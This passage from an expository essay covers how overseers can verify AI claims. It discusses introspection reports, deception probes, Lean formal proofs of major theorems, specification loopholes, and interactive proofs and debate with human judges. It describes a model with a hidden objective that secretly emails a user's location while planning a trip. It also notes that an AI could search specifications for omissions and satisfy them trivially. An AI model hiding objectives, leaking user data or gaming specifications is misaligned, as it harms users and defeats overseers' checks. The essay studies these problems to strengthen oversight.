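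After a little additional training, the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models reported the state correctly on every held-out task. The information was in the models and they could learn to report it, but asking them before that training was not a useful way to find it. These models are small for 2026, and Lindsey found that the most capable models he tested did best, so the gap may narrow. He still describes failure as the norm. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on whether models have privileged access to their own states mixed.

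### Is there a relation for an AI's aims?

In all these experiments, the relation being checked is that the report matches what the experimenter put into the model. Outside the laboratory, nobody has put anything in, or at least nobody knows what training has put in, so reports can't be checked this way.

A probe is not an adequate replacement, because even a sound proof of its output would not tell the overseer whether the model was deceptive. "This probe, applied to this model's activations on this input, outputs *no deception*" is an exact statement about a computation. Anyone with the model can check it, and a company that wants to keep its model secret could in principle prove it in zero-knowledge. But researchers train probes on cases where they know the right label. Ferrara's probe works because he decided in each run which direction to add. When no one has labelled the aim, a probe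 has the same problem as the reporter in the vault. It may have learned to detect something that went along with deception in the training examples but doesn't in the case at hand.

Admissions are easier to verify than denials because they often contain something to check, so it is tolerable if most of them are false. Suppose one model in a thousand has a hidden objective, and questioning catches it but also draws false admissions from 1 per cent of the others, the upper end of what Li and colleagues found. Then about ten of every eleven admissions are false. But if a model confesses to sending the user's location to a certain address, the overseer can search the record of its messages for that address, and a matching entry is a witness that anyone can verify.

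The denial "I have no hidden objective" comes with no witness, because it claims that something doesn't exist, like the claim that no renaming turns one graph into the other. For graphs, the verifier can make up for the missing witness by secretly picking one of the two, shuffling its labels and asking the prover which one it came from. To do the same for hidden objectives, an overseer would need questions that a model without them can answer and a model with them can't, however clever it is. Nobody knows how to write such questions, since a model that has a hidden objective can usually work out what a model without one would say.

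## Writing the claim as a formal relation

Nobody knows how to write a relation for "I have no hidden objective", but mathematicians can write one for most of the claims they make, and a computer can then check the proofs. Mathematics is therefore the best setting for a checker who knows less than the prover. Even in mathematics, someone first has to translate the claim from ordinary language into an exact statement, and the computer can't tell whether the translation is correct.

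### From a sentence to a statement

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, a function on the complex numbers that encodes the distribution of the primes. The usual summary is that every zero of the function (every point where its value is 0) has real part 1/2. Mathematicians know that this doesn't apply to the "trivial zeros" at −2, −4, −6 and so on, but a formal statement has to exclude them explicitly, or it would be false.

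Mathlib, the main library of formal mathematics for the proof assistant Lean, contains a definition of the hypothesis that amounts to this:

$$\forall s \in \mathbb{C}:\quad \zeta(s) = 0,\ \ s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\},\ \ s \ne 1 \ \implies\ \text{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The definition includes the condition $s \ne 1$ because the zeta function has no value at 1. Every function in Lean must return something for every input, so the library gives $\zeta(1)$ a filler value, and the condition keeps that value from affecting the claim.

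The symbol $\zeta$ also needs a definition, which rests on definitions of complex numbers, infinite sums and much else. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe the project that formalized this theory, including the statement of the hypothesis. They wrote before anyone had claimed a machine-made proof, so they could not have shaped the statement to suit one.

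### Proofs that a small program can check

A formal proof is one that a computer can check all the way down to the axioms and the basic rules of logic. Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013, is a programming language for writing such proofs. Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions that new proofs can use, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

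A small example shows what a proof looks like as data. A number $a$ is even if there is some $k$ with $a = k + k$. A proof that 6 is even consists of the number 3 together with a check that $3 + 3 = 6$. A proof that the sum of *any* two even numbers is even can't list all the cases, so it takes the form of a function. Given a number $k$ that shows $a$ is even and a number $m$ that shows $b$ is even, the function returns $k + m$, along with a derivation of

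$$(k + k) + (m + m) = (k + m) + (k + m)$$

from the rules of arithmetic. One can check this function without trying any particular numbers.

A small program at the core of Lean, the kernel, does the checking. It confirms that each step of the proof follows from the definitions, the axioms and the earlier steps. If $x$ is the formal statement and $w$ the proof, the relation is

$$R(x, w) = 1 \iff \text{the kernel accepts } w \text{ as a proof of } x \text{ from the permitted axioms},$$

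and the kernel is the verification predicate. It makes no difference who found $w$ or how, so the overseer doesn't have to trust the AI that wrote it.

The condition about axioms is needed because Lean lets authors add their own. A prover who adds the claim as an axiom can prove it in one line. Lean also has a placeholder, *sorry*, that stands in for a missing proof. Checkers therefore have Lean list the axioms a theorem depends on, including the one *sorry* uses, and they normally accept only three standard axioms. One treats equivalent statements as equal, another allows choosing an element from any non-empty collection, and the third is used to group objects that count as the same.

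Completeness is weaker here than in the three-colouring protocol. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent system of axioms of this kind cannot prove some true statements about whole numbers. Other true statements may have only proofs that are too long to write down. An AI's failure to prove a claim is therefore no sign that the claim is false. Soundness, however, does not depend on chance. If the axioms are consistent and the kernel has no bugs, the kernel will never accept a proof of a false statement.

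Bugs in Lean are a more practical concern than inconsistent axioms. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner showing that one can translate ordinary set theory into a system like Lean's, and that system back into set theory with some extra axioms. Anyone who doubts Lean's logic should therefore probably have similar doubts about the foundations that most mathematicians already use. But Lean has had at least one bug that affected soundness, and an AI searching for anything the kernel will accept might find another. The usual defence is to check the same proof with several kernels written in different programming languages. The Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another.

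Mathematicians publish the proof for anyone to read, so none of this is zero-knowledge. A prover could in principle show that it holds a Lean proof of at most a given length without revealing it, since the existence of such a proof is an NP statement. But an overseer who can see the whole witness doesn't need this.

### What AI systems proved in 2026

Without a formal proof, experts have to check an AI's mathematics. In February 2026, OpenAI released its model's attempts at First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems. The company acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, made the same complaint in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, describing models making mistakes that no human who understood the terms would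 make.

Formal proofs used to take too much work to be a general solution. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour. AI systems now do much of the writing of formal proofs, which mathematicians call autoformalisation.

In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of its model Claude had improved a result related to the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6 per cent of the relevant zeros lie where they all would if the hypothesis were true, and Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2 per cent. An employee who isn't a mathematician had asked it to attempt the full hypothesis, and its first 650 ideas failed. Two mathematicians at the company studied the argument, two outside experts examined the paper, and Claude and another employee produced a Lean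 version. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* appeared at about the same time, also with Lean code. Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems its model had tried and failed to solve.

The next month, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in 1995, so the advance was in how the proof was checked. After Wiles first presented his proof in 1993, reviewers found a serious gap during two months of intensive review, and he spent a year repairing it. Claude wrote the formal version in 11 days, largely on its own, in 13 million lines of Lean with 29,500 intermediate theorems. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and a comparison program confirmed that its statement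 of the theorem matches the one in Mathlib.

OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts in October was more mixed. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a community project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, says in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that around 45 per cent of the papers came with some Lean code. His count of 290 papers, however, works out at 40 per cent. In about 38 of those 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries. That leaves about 252 papers, or 35 per cent of the total, with code that at least appears to address the main result.

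As Buzzard notes, OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that the code helps, because three papers picked at random would all lack code about one time in five.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He released about 17 million lines of Lean and no conventional written proof. A day later, in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib declared full confidence in the result. They had applied four tests that Buzzard had set out the week before:

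1. The formal statement is the right one. It is Mathlib's own, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement. Volunteers wrote a separate file containing only the statement and importing only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical.
4. The proof is valid. Several kernels by different authors accepted it, including two that come with their own formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false one.

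Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the exported proof takes up 61.6 gigabytes. One kernel checked it in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another took just over three minutes on 64. The time doesn't depend on length alone, because a single step can require a long computation by the kernel. Five of the proof's 175,187 modules ran past one checker's default limit for this reason, and passed once Sutherland raised it. He ran the checks with Claude Code, a programming tool that uses the same family of models that had helped to find the proof. Despite this overlap, people don't have to take his word for the results, because anyone with a large enough computer can download the files and repeat the checks.

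A verifier that distrusts the prover also has to protect its own machine. The final checks used an inert export of the proof, so any malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Similarly, Buzzard first tried to compile the Fermat proof in an isolated environment in case the AI's code deleted his files.

The mathematician James Maynard remarks in IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human yet fully understands the new proof. So far, it has had much the same effect as a zero-knowledge proof, because people are convinced that the hypothesis is true but have learned little about why. Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, however, it is open to study, and *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) already divides the argument into 14 components and links the steps to the code.

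### A valid proof of the wrong claim

Lean can confirm that an argument establishes the claim written in the file, but not that this claim matches the famous problem, as the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* noted. For the Riemann hypothesis, people could check the match by reading a short definition in a library they already trusted.

Buzzard shows how easily a short definition can go wrong. His example looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

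$$\forall a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N}:\quad n \ge 3 \implies a^n + b^n \ne c^n.$$

In Lean, however, the natural numbers include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. This mistake is fairly harmless, because it makes the statement false, so no proof of it will pass. The false statement would be more dangerous as an assumption, because anything follows from a false assumption. For example, "if this statement holds, then the Riemann hypothesis holds" has a short, valid proof.

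A mistake that makes a statement too easy can go unnoticed. Suppose a company asks an AI for a program $f$ that sorts lists of numbers, with a proof that it works, and writes the specification as

$$\forall \ell:\quad \text{Sorted}(f(\ell)),$$

where a list is sorted if no number in it is larger than the one after it. The AI supplies a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has nothing out of order, so the program meets the specification, and the kernel is right to accept the proof.

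The obvious repairs leave gaps. If the output must have the same length as the input, the program can return a list of zeros. If it must contain the same numbers, the program can turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 unless the specification also counts repeats. The standard solution is to require that the output be a rearrangement of the input:

$$\forall \ell:\quad \text{Sorted}(f(\ell)) \ \text{ and } \ f(\ell) \text{ is a rearrangement of } \ell.$$

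A list of numbers has only one sorted rearrangement, so requiring the program to output it rules out every wrong answer. But this requirement doesn't limit the running time. A program that tries every ordering in turn would satisfy it but take impossibly long on a list of a few dozen numbers.

Lean's conventions can also make a claim too easy. Subtracting one natural number from another has to give a natural number, so Lean stops at zero and $3 - 5$ equals 0. Suppose a bank wants to rule out overdrafts and requires that the balance $b$ after any withdrawal $w$ is never negative:

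$$\forall b, w \in \mathbb{N}:\quad b - w \ge 0.$$

In Lean this is true of all natural numbers, so it places no restriction on the bank's software. A program could let a customer with £3 take out £5, record a balance of £0, and still satisfy the statement. The bank should instead require $w \le b$ before it allows a withdrawal. If the bank had used integers, where $3 - 5$ is −2, the original statement would have been false and the failed proof would have revealed the missing condition.

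### When the statement itself runs to thousands of lines

An experienced reader would catch the bank's mistake at once, but some statements are too long to check quickly. Buzzard describes a draft formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, that needs over 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib doesn't yet contain. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's formal statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully.

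He thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. If the definition of one group on the list were wrong, the real group would probably be missing, the classification would be false, and no proof would exist. But a proof doesn't rule out a definition that is too loose. If one definition covered every finite simple group, the theorem would be easy to prove and uninteresting, so somebody still has to read the definitions.

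An AI that translates a whole paper into Lean translates both the statement and the proof. Lean's kernel catches mistakes in the proof, but it can't compare the statement with the original sentence. Someone has to judge each translation, which also makes it hard to measure how often translations preserve meaning. Evaluations usually compare an AI's specification with one that an expert wrote by hand, which has limited test sets to a few hundred simple problems, according to the newsletter *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025).

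The newsletter lists two attempts to go further. VeriEquivBench, a set of 2,389 programming puzzles, replaces the expert's version with an equivalence score that a computer can verify. The score can show that two formal objects agree, but not that either is what the user meant. VerifyThisBench gives a model a description in ordinary language and requires it to write the specification, the program and the proof. OpenAI's o3-mini succeeded less than 4 per cent of the time. That figure doesn't isolate translation errors, since many attempts failed to compile.

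The 38 mismatches among OpenAI's 290 papers, about 13 per cent, aren't an error rate for translation either. Buzzard suspects OpenAI published before some of the formalisations were finished. He has no particular reason to expect the remaining papers to fail his tests, but at the time of writing nobody had applied those tests systematically.

The person who made the original claim is well placed to notice when a definition in the formal statement no longer matches what they meant. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, explains how mathematicians can use AI to formalise their own papers. There is no such author to consult when an AI formalises a whole field, or when the AI made the original claim. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support large-scale formalisation but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

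### Programs that come with proofs

Software is the main area outside mathematics where people already write formal specifications. The largest benchmark of AI-written verified code in the newsletter's list contains 12,504 specifications. Given a specification, general-purpose models produced a program with an accepted proof 27 per cent of the time in Lean, 44 per cent in Verus and 82 per cent in Dafny. Verus and Dafny are languages that leave much of the proving to automatic solvers, which may account for part of the difference. On a related task in Dafny, the success rate rose from 68 to 96 per cent within a year. (These figures are second-hand, since the newsletter's author had a language model rewrite the papers' abstracts and didn't check the results.)

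The low rates for Lean are also out of date and are probably a poor guide to current models. On another benchmark from 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 12.5 per cent of its Lean programs to compile, and about a year later a newer Claude wrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Even a success in the largest benchmark means only that the program meets the specification it was given.

A general-purpose AI has since converted zlib, a widely used program for compressing data, into Lean and proved a theorem about it. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, a set of slides from May, displays the theorem. Writing $C$ for compression, $D$ for decompression and $v$ for the compression level, it amounts to

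$$\forall d, v:\quad \text{size}(d) < 2^{30} \text{ bytes} \implies D(C(d, v)) = d.$$

In March, de Moura described the result as a proof for every possible input, but the theorem he showed in May covers only inputs smaller than one gibibyte, which users with larger files would need to know.

The theorem also doesn't require the program to make anything smaller. If $C$ and $D$ both returned their input unchanged, $D(C(d, v))$ would still equal $d$. The AI's version of zlib does compress data, but this was established by running the original program's tests, which it passed, rather than by the proof. The theorem does show that the program never corrupts a file within the size limit, which no set of tests could establish.

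Some AI systems now write the specifications themselves. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes AI agents that study a codebase, decide what should be true of it and try to prove it, with almost no human labour. On three real projects, they produced over 1,200 theorems and found bugs in a drone's autopilot. The bugs are the more convincing result, since a programmer can reproduce them without trusting the agents' judgement. The number of theorems means little until someone has checked what they state, because an AI that chooses its own specifications can choose ones that are easy to prove.

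### Overseeing AI through specifications

In SoTA Letters' *Proofs, Not Prayers*, Max von Hippel, who co-founded a company that works on autoformalisation, proposes using formal methods to oversee AI. For example, an AI asked to build a calculator app would also have to deliver a proof that the app has certain properties, such as no security holes or unintended behaviour. A proof assistant would check the proof before anyone relied on the app. He also suggests monitors that enforce fixed rules about what an AI may do while it runs, such as which files it may open.

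This approach is attractive because the check doesn't depend on the AI's motives. Von Hippel is sceptical of training models to refuse harmful requests, because a criminal and a bank's own security engineer both need to know how to break into computers, and the model can't distinguish their requests. With a specification, the overseer only has to decide what the finished product must do. The approach should also keep working as models improve, since a more capable AI can write longer programs but can also prove more about them, and the checker stays the same.

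The main objection is that there is no agreed specification for "safe" or "helpful". A person can recognise an unhelpful answer without being able to state a rule that all helpful answers satisfy, and two people may disagree about the same answer. Von Hippel accepts that his approach is limited to what one can prove or disprove, and says it wouldn't stop a model from teaching someone to make a chemical weapon. The problem extends beyond such broad terms. *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* argues that getting specifications out of people, and checking that they are the right ones, is a difficulty in its own right that deserves much more funding.

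The newsletter also points out that a specification can omit things that matter in practice. A proof may establish that a password checker accepts only the correct password. But if the program compares one letter at a time and stops at the first mistake, an attacker can work out the password by timing the responses. The attack succeeds even though the proof is valid, because the specification doesn't mention time. An AI looking for a way around a specification would have reason to search for such omissions.

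Supporters of formal oversight can reply that many narrower properties do have clear specifications and are worth checking. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from the software verification company Galois, gives the example of Amazon's S3 storage service, whose security controls run automatic solvers about a billion times a day. This works because the questions are simple enough to express in a restricted logical language, and nobody has to define "secure" in general.

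This reply seems correct but incomplete. Take the model that planned a day trip while secretly emailing the user's location to an outside address. An overseer can't write a specification for the model's aims, but can write one for its messages. It might require every recipient to be on a list the user has approved. A program can check that rule before each message goes out, whatever the model intends, and this check would have blocked the leak.

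The rule wouldn't stop the model from putting the location in a message to an approved recipient who shouldn't have it. The overseer could add a rule against messages that contain the user's address or coordinates, but the model could still write "two doors down from the bakery on the square". To decide whether that sentence reveals the user's location, the overseer needs a reader who understands it and knows the town.

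## When the check depends on human judgement

A program can check whether a recipient is on a list of approved addresses, but a person has to judge whether "two doors down from the bakery on the square" gives away where someone lives. We can still write a predicate for this, as a program that shows a person a sentence at certain points and takes their yes or no as the next bit. But nobody can write down the steps the person takes to reach that answer.

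Complexity theorists model the person as an oracle. Anyone can put a question $q$ to it and get an answer $O(q)$, here 1 for yes and 0 for no, but nobody has a description of how it works. The relation becomes

$$R^O(x, w) = 1 \iff \text{the program } M \text{ accepts } (x, w) \text{ after putting its questions to } O.$$

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of an AI that drafts contracts. Misplaced commas in contracts and laws have cost companies and governments millions, so every passage has to be correct, meaning that a competent lawyer would approve it. Training the AI would take many drafts, and having lawyers read each one in full would cost too much.

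A short witness is still useful here. If the AI claims that a contract contradicts itself, it can point to the two clauses, and a lawyer can read them and decide. A lawyer who judges well will accept a real contradiction and reject a false one. But the lawyer has to see the evidence, and a claim that rests on 10,000 such judgements takes 10,000 readings. For ordinary computations, cryptographers can hide the evidence and save the verifier most of the work, but their standard methods don't work when the predicate depends on a person's judgement.

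### Hiding the evidence takes the code of the check

The three-colouring protocol covers other problems by breaking the predicate into logical steps and turning each step into a piece of a graph. Designing the piece for "$a$ and $b$" requires knowing when "$a$ and $b$" is true, so designing one for "the lawyer approves this clause" would require knowing which clauses the lawyer approves. A complete list would be enough, but a clause of 40 characters, at eight bits each, has $2^{320}$ possible versions, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

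Rosulek showed in *Must you know the code of f to securely compute f?* (2012) that no protocol avoids this problem in general. He considered the claim that some $w$ gives $f(w) = x$, where $f$ is a one-way function that the prover and the verifier can both evaluate but whose code neither can use. He proved that no protocol can prove this claim for every one-way function and also hide $w$, assuming that some one-way functions never send two inputs to the same output. The result holds even if the protocol only has to keep an honest verifier from working out $w$, which is a weaker requirement than zero-knowledge.

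The proof depends on whether the verifier ever evaluates $f$ at $w$ during the conversation.

- If it does so with more than negligible probability, $w$ is among the verifier's own questions, and the protocol hasn't hidden it.
- If it almost never does, replace $f$ with a function $f'$ that is the same everywhere except at $w$, where it takes a value that $f$ never produces. No input gives $x$ any more, so the claim is false. But a prover that carries on as before still convinces the verifier, who never asks about the one input where $f$ and $f'$ differ.

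The same reasoning applies to a lawyer. If the verifier never shows the lawyer the clause, the protocol would run the same way with a lawyer who would reject it. Chiesa and colleagues' theorem about checks that consult an outside source leads to the same conclusion for oversight.

Rosulek's theorem has limits. If both sides can work out the code of $f$ by querying it, they can use an ordinary protocol. (Similarly, an overseer could train a model to imitate the lawyer, use the model's code, and accept its mistakes.) Rosulek also found functions that two parties can compute securely without the code. These are based on signatures that a signer issues without seeing the message. And in his model only the prover and the verifier can consult $f$, so the theorem doesn't cover a trusted third party who reads the evidence and signs a verdict. But general-purpose proofs still need the code, and Liang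 and Pandey, in *Towards a Unified Approach to Black-Box Constructions of Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describe this need as inherent.

### Saving effort takes answers that nobody can give

Giving up on hiding the evidence doesn't restore the saving of effort. Shamir's theorem about interactive proofs is usually written IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems that have such proofs and PSPACE is the class that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The proof replaces logic with arithmetic, a step called arithmetisation:

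$$x \text{ and } y \;\to\; xy, \qquad \text{not } x \;\to\; 1 - x, \qquad x \text{ or } y \;\to\; 1 - (1-x)(1-y).$$

When 1 stands for true and 0 for false, each expression gives the same result as the logic it replaces. But it also has a value when $x$ and $y$ are other numbers, and the verifier can use those values to catch a cheating prover.

To see how, we can use a small finite field, the numbers 0 to 6, and keep only the remainder on division by 7 after every calculation. The formula "$x$ and $y$" is true for one of the four combinations of true and false, since $0 \cdot 0 + 0 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 0 + 1 \cdot 1 = 1$. Suppose a cheating prover claims it's true for two.

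1. The prover has to send a formula for the total with $x$ left open. The correct one is $x \cdot 0 + x \cdot 1 = x$, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1, and the verifier checks that they add up to the claimed 2. So the prover sends $2x$ instead.
2. The verifier picks a random value for $x$, say 3. According to the prover's formula, the total of $3y$ over $y = 0$ and $y = 1$ should be 6. It is really 3.
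3. The prover has to send a formula for $3y$ whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 6. It sends $6y$.
4. The verifier picks a random value for $y$, say 5. The prover's formula gives $6 \cdot 5 = 30$, which reduces to 2. The verifier works out $xy = 3 \cdot 5 = 15$ for itself, which reduces to 1, and rejects.

Two different formulas whose graphs are straight lines agree for at most one of the seven numbers, so the prover has at most a 1/7 chance of getting lucky in each round and at most 2/7 overall. In a field with about a million elements, this overall limit falls to about two in a million. A formula with 100 variables has $2^{100}$ combinations of true and false, but the verifier needs only 100 rounds and one evaluation of the formula at the end.

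Suppose a contract has four clauses, numbered (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), and the AI claims that the lawyer would approve all of them. Let $O(x, y)$ be the lawyer's verdict on clause $(x, y)$. The same procedure ends with the verifier needing $O(3, 5)$, but there is no clause (3,5) for the lawyer to read.

One can define a value there by extending the four verdicts to a polynomial:

$$\tilde{O}(x,y) = O(0,0)(1-x)(1-y) + O(0,1)(1-x)y + O(1,0)\,x(1-y) + O(1,1)\,xy.$$

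At (3,5), after reducing the coefficients, this comes to

$$O(0,0) + 4\,O(0,1) + 2\,O(1,0) + O(1,1).$$

The value is 1 if the lawyer approves every clause and 4 if the lawyer rejects only clause (0,1). To calculate it, the verifier needs all four verdicts. For a contract with a million clauses, it would need a million verdicts, so it would have to do the whole check itself.

### Theorems that survive an oracle

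A theorem relativises if it stays true when every party can consult the same oracle. IP = PSPACE doesn't relativise, because it fails with probability 1 relative to a random oracle, whose answer to each question is fixed by a single coin toss. For the failure of this and related theorems, Brown-Cohen and his co-authors cite two 1994 papers, one by Richard Chang and six colleagues and one by Lance Fortnow.

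To see why, suppose the AI claims that the oracle answers yes to an odd number of the $2^{40}$ questions that are 40 bits long. A computer could check this with very little memory by going through the questions in turn and noting only whether the count so far is odd. Suppose also that a protocol lets an honest prover convince a verifier that asks the oracle a million questions. Flipping the oracle's answer to one randomly chosen question makes a true claim false. A prover that behaves as before still convinces the verifier unless the verifier asks that question, which has a chance of less than one in a million. Since the coin tosses were just as likely to produce the flipped oracle as the original, the protocol can't be reliable on a typical random oracle.

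A similar problem arises for checks of realistic size, which never need $2^{40}$ human judgements. *How to Avoid Debate* describes a 2025 result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no interactive proof relativises for all computations, even when the honest prover has to do only a feasible amount of work. If a check asks 10,000 questions of a random oracle and the result depends on every answer, the verifier has to ask all 10,000.

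Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute draws from this the rule of thumb that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety, because we can put questions to people but can't write a person as a circuit or evaluate one at points of a finite field. He calls this a heuristic, partly because he has no exact definition of a non-relativising result. He adds that someone may find an application that breaks the rule, which could be good news, since methods that don't relativise are often stronger. The rule doesn't apply where the verifier is a program that people fully understand, such as Lean's kernel. A result that relativises may still be useless in practice, because an oracle that everyone can consult represents the limits of human intuition but not those of the machine.

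### One prover, if the check can tolerate mistakes

*How to Avoid Debate* keeps a single prover and restricts the kind of check allowed. A check is $\varepsilon$-robust if changing up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers never changes its result on any input.

Suppose an AI claims that most of the 10,000 complaints in an archive are justified, meaning that a certain reviewer would say so. If the reviewer would call 7,000 justified, the claim stays true even after any 500 verdicts (5 per cent) are changed. If the number is only 5,001, changing one verdict can make the claim false. The definition requires robustness for every input, so a claim about "most" complaints meets it only if no archive the AI might face is close to evenly split.

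The simplest of the protocols goes like this.

1. The prover carries out the check and lists every question along with the oracle's answer.
2. It commits to the list using a hash tree, which produces a short string for a list of any length and lets the prover open one entry at a time.
3. It gives a succinct argument, which is far shorter than the computation it concerns, that it knows a list that matches the commitment and makes the program accept.
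4. The verifier picks entries at random. The prover opens them, and the verifier puts those questions to the oracle itself.

If more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the listed answers are wrong, each random check finds a wrong one with probability greater than $\varepsilon$, so $k$ checks all miss with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^k$. For $\varepsilon$ = 5 per cent, 90 checks all miss less than 1 per cent of the time, whether the list has 10,000 entries or 10 million. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ or fewer are wrong, the result is still right, because the check is robust to that many errors. Unlike in three-colouring, a false claim therefore always fails more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the possible checks.

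This protocol is an argument, since a prover with unlimited computing power could open the hash tree falsely. *How to Avoid Debate* also gives two protocols that are sound against any prover. They use interactive proofs of proximity, in which the verifier reads a few entries of a long list and rejects if the list is far from every acceptable one. Here the verifier has to get the entries from the prover instead of reading them directly, as it normally would, so it must also check that each question is one the program would really have asked.

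An ordinary interactive proof can establish this if no question depends on an earlier answer. But some questions do, such as "given that a bicycle counts as a vehicle, does clause 9 apply?" The prover could then change its account of the earlier answers to suit the later ones. To prevent this, the prover has to start by sending a checksum for each layer of questions. A checksum is a string that is shorter than the list of answers and differs between any two lists close to the same original.

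The table gives the resources required, where $\ell$ is the number of questions in the check, $D$ is the length of the check's longest chain of steps, $d$ is the number of layers of questions, and $n$ is the length of the input. In the first two rows, the chance of accepting a false claim is at most $2^{-\sigma}$. The tilde hides logarithmic factors and the length of a question.

| Setting | Cheating prover | Questions to the oracle | Verifier's running time | Rounds |
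|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust check, no question depends on an earlier answer | Unlimited | $O(\sigma/\varepsilon)$ | $\tilde{O}(\sigma(\varepsilon \ell D + 1/\varepsilon + n))$ | $\tilde{O}(D)$ |
| Robust check, $d$ layers of questions | Unlimited | $\tilde{O}(\sigma d/\varepsilon)$ | $\tilde{O}(\sigma d(\varepsilon \ell D + 1/\varepsilon + n))$ | $\tilde{O}(dD)$ |
| Robust check with a hash tree | Polynomial time | $O(1/\varepsilon)$ | $\tilde{O}(1/\varepsilon + n)$ | $O(1)$ |
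| Low-degree oracle | Polynomial time | 1 | $\tilde{O}(n)$ | $\tilde{O}(1)$ |

In the first two settings, a more robust check takes less of the person's time but more of the computer's. With $\varepsilon$ at 5 per cent, the person answers few questions, but the program's running time grows in proportion to $\ell$, as it would if the program went through the whole list. This is usually worthwhile, since computing is much cheaper than a lawyer's time.

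A bigger difficulty is that many important checks aren't robust. *How to Avoid Debate* argues that robustness is natural for human judgement, since people make mistakes and a result that depends on one answer doesn't mean much. That seems right for the archive of complaints. But the paper's main example is the contract, where one bad clause can ruin the whole document. The claim "every clause is sound" isn't robust, because changing one verdict makes it false. If one clause in 10,000 is bad, 90 random checks miss it more than 99 per cent of the time.

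### One prover, if the oracle is a polynomial

The last row of the table doesn't require a robust check. It requires an oracle that is itself a polynomial of low degree, so that it has an answer at points like (3,5). The prover commits to one polynomial, $G$, that encodes all the questions, and another, $F$, that encodes all the answers. It then gives a succinct argument that the program accepts with those answers. The verifier picks a random point $u$ from a large field, has the prover open both commitments there, and checks that

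$$F(u) = O(G(u)),$$

which takes a single question to the oracle. If even one of the encoded answers is wrong, $F(u)$ and $O(G(u))$ are different polynomials in $u$. Two different polynomials of degree at most 1,000 agree at no more than 1,000 points, so in a field with a billion elements the verifier misses the error at most one time in a million.

*How to Avoid Debate* suggests using a database as the oracle, because anyone who has all its entries can extend them to a polynomial, as with the four clauses. In *Affine Relativization*, Aydınlıoğlu and Bach (2017) show that the part of Shamir's theorem that fails relative to some oracles holds relative to every oracle that is similarly encoded, using a suitable algebraic code. They also show that, if one-way functions exist, the zero-knowledge theorem for NP holds relative to these encoded oracles.

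The method could work for a fixed archive, such as a register of patents, if a trusted party prepares the extension once for many verifiers to use. It doesn't work for a lawyer, because $G(u)$ is almost never a real question, and preparing the extension in advance would require the lawyer's verdict on every clause that could ever come up.

### Two provers and a single disputed step

Another way to save the person's time is to add a second prover that argues against the first. Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 and called it debate. They showed that two provers with unlimited computing power can enable a weak judge to decide any problem in PSPACE. Unlike Shamir's theorem, their result relativises.

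Brown-Cohen and colleagues wanted debates that real models could carry out, so their honest prover needs only about as much work as the check itself. The dishonest prover may have unlimited power. If the person always gives the same answer to the same question, the protocol is short:

1. Prover A writes out every step of the check, including the answer it expects from the person at each question.
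2. Prover B names one step that it says is wrong.
3. The verifier looks at that step only, and asks the person if the step is a question for them.

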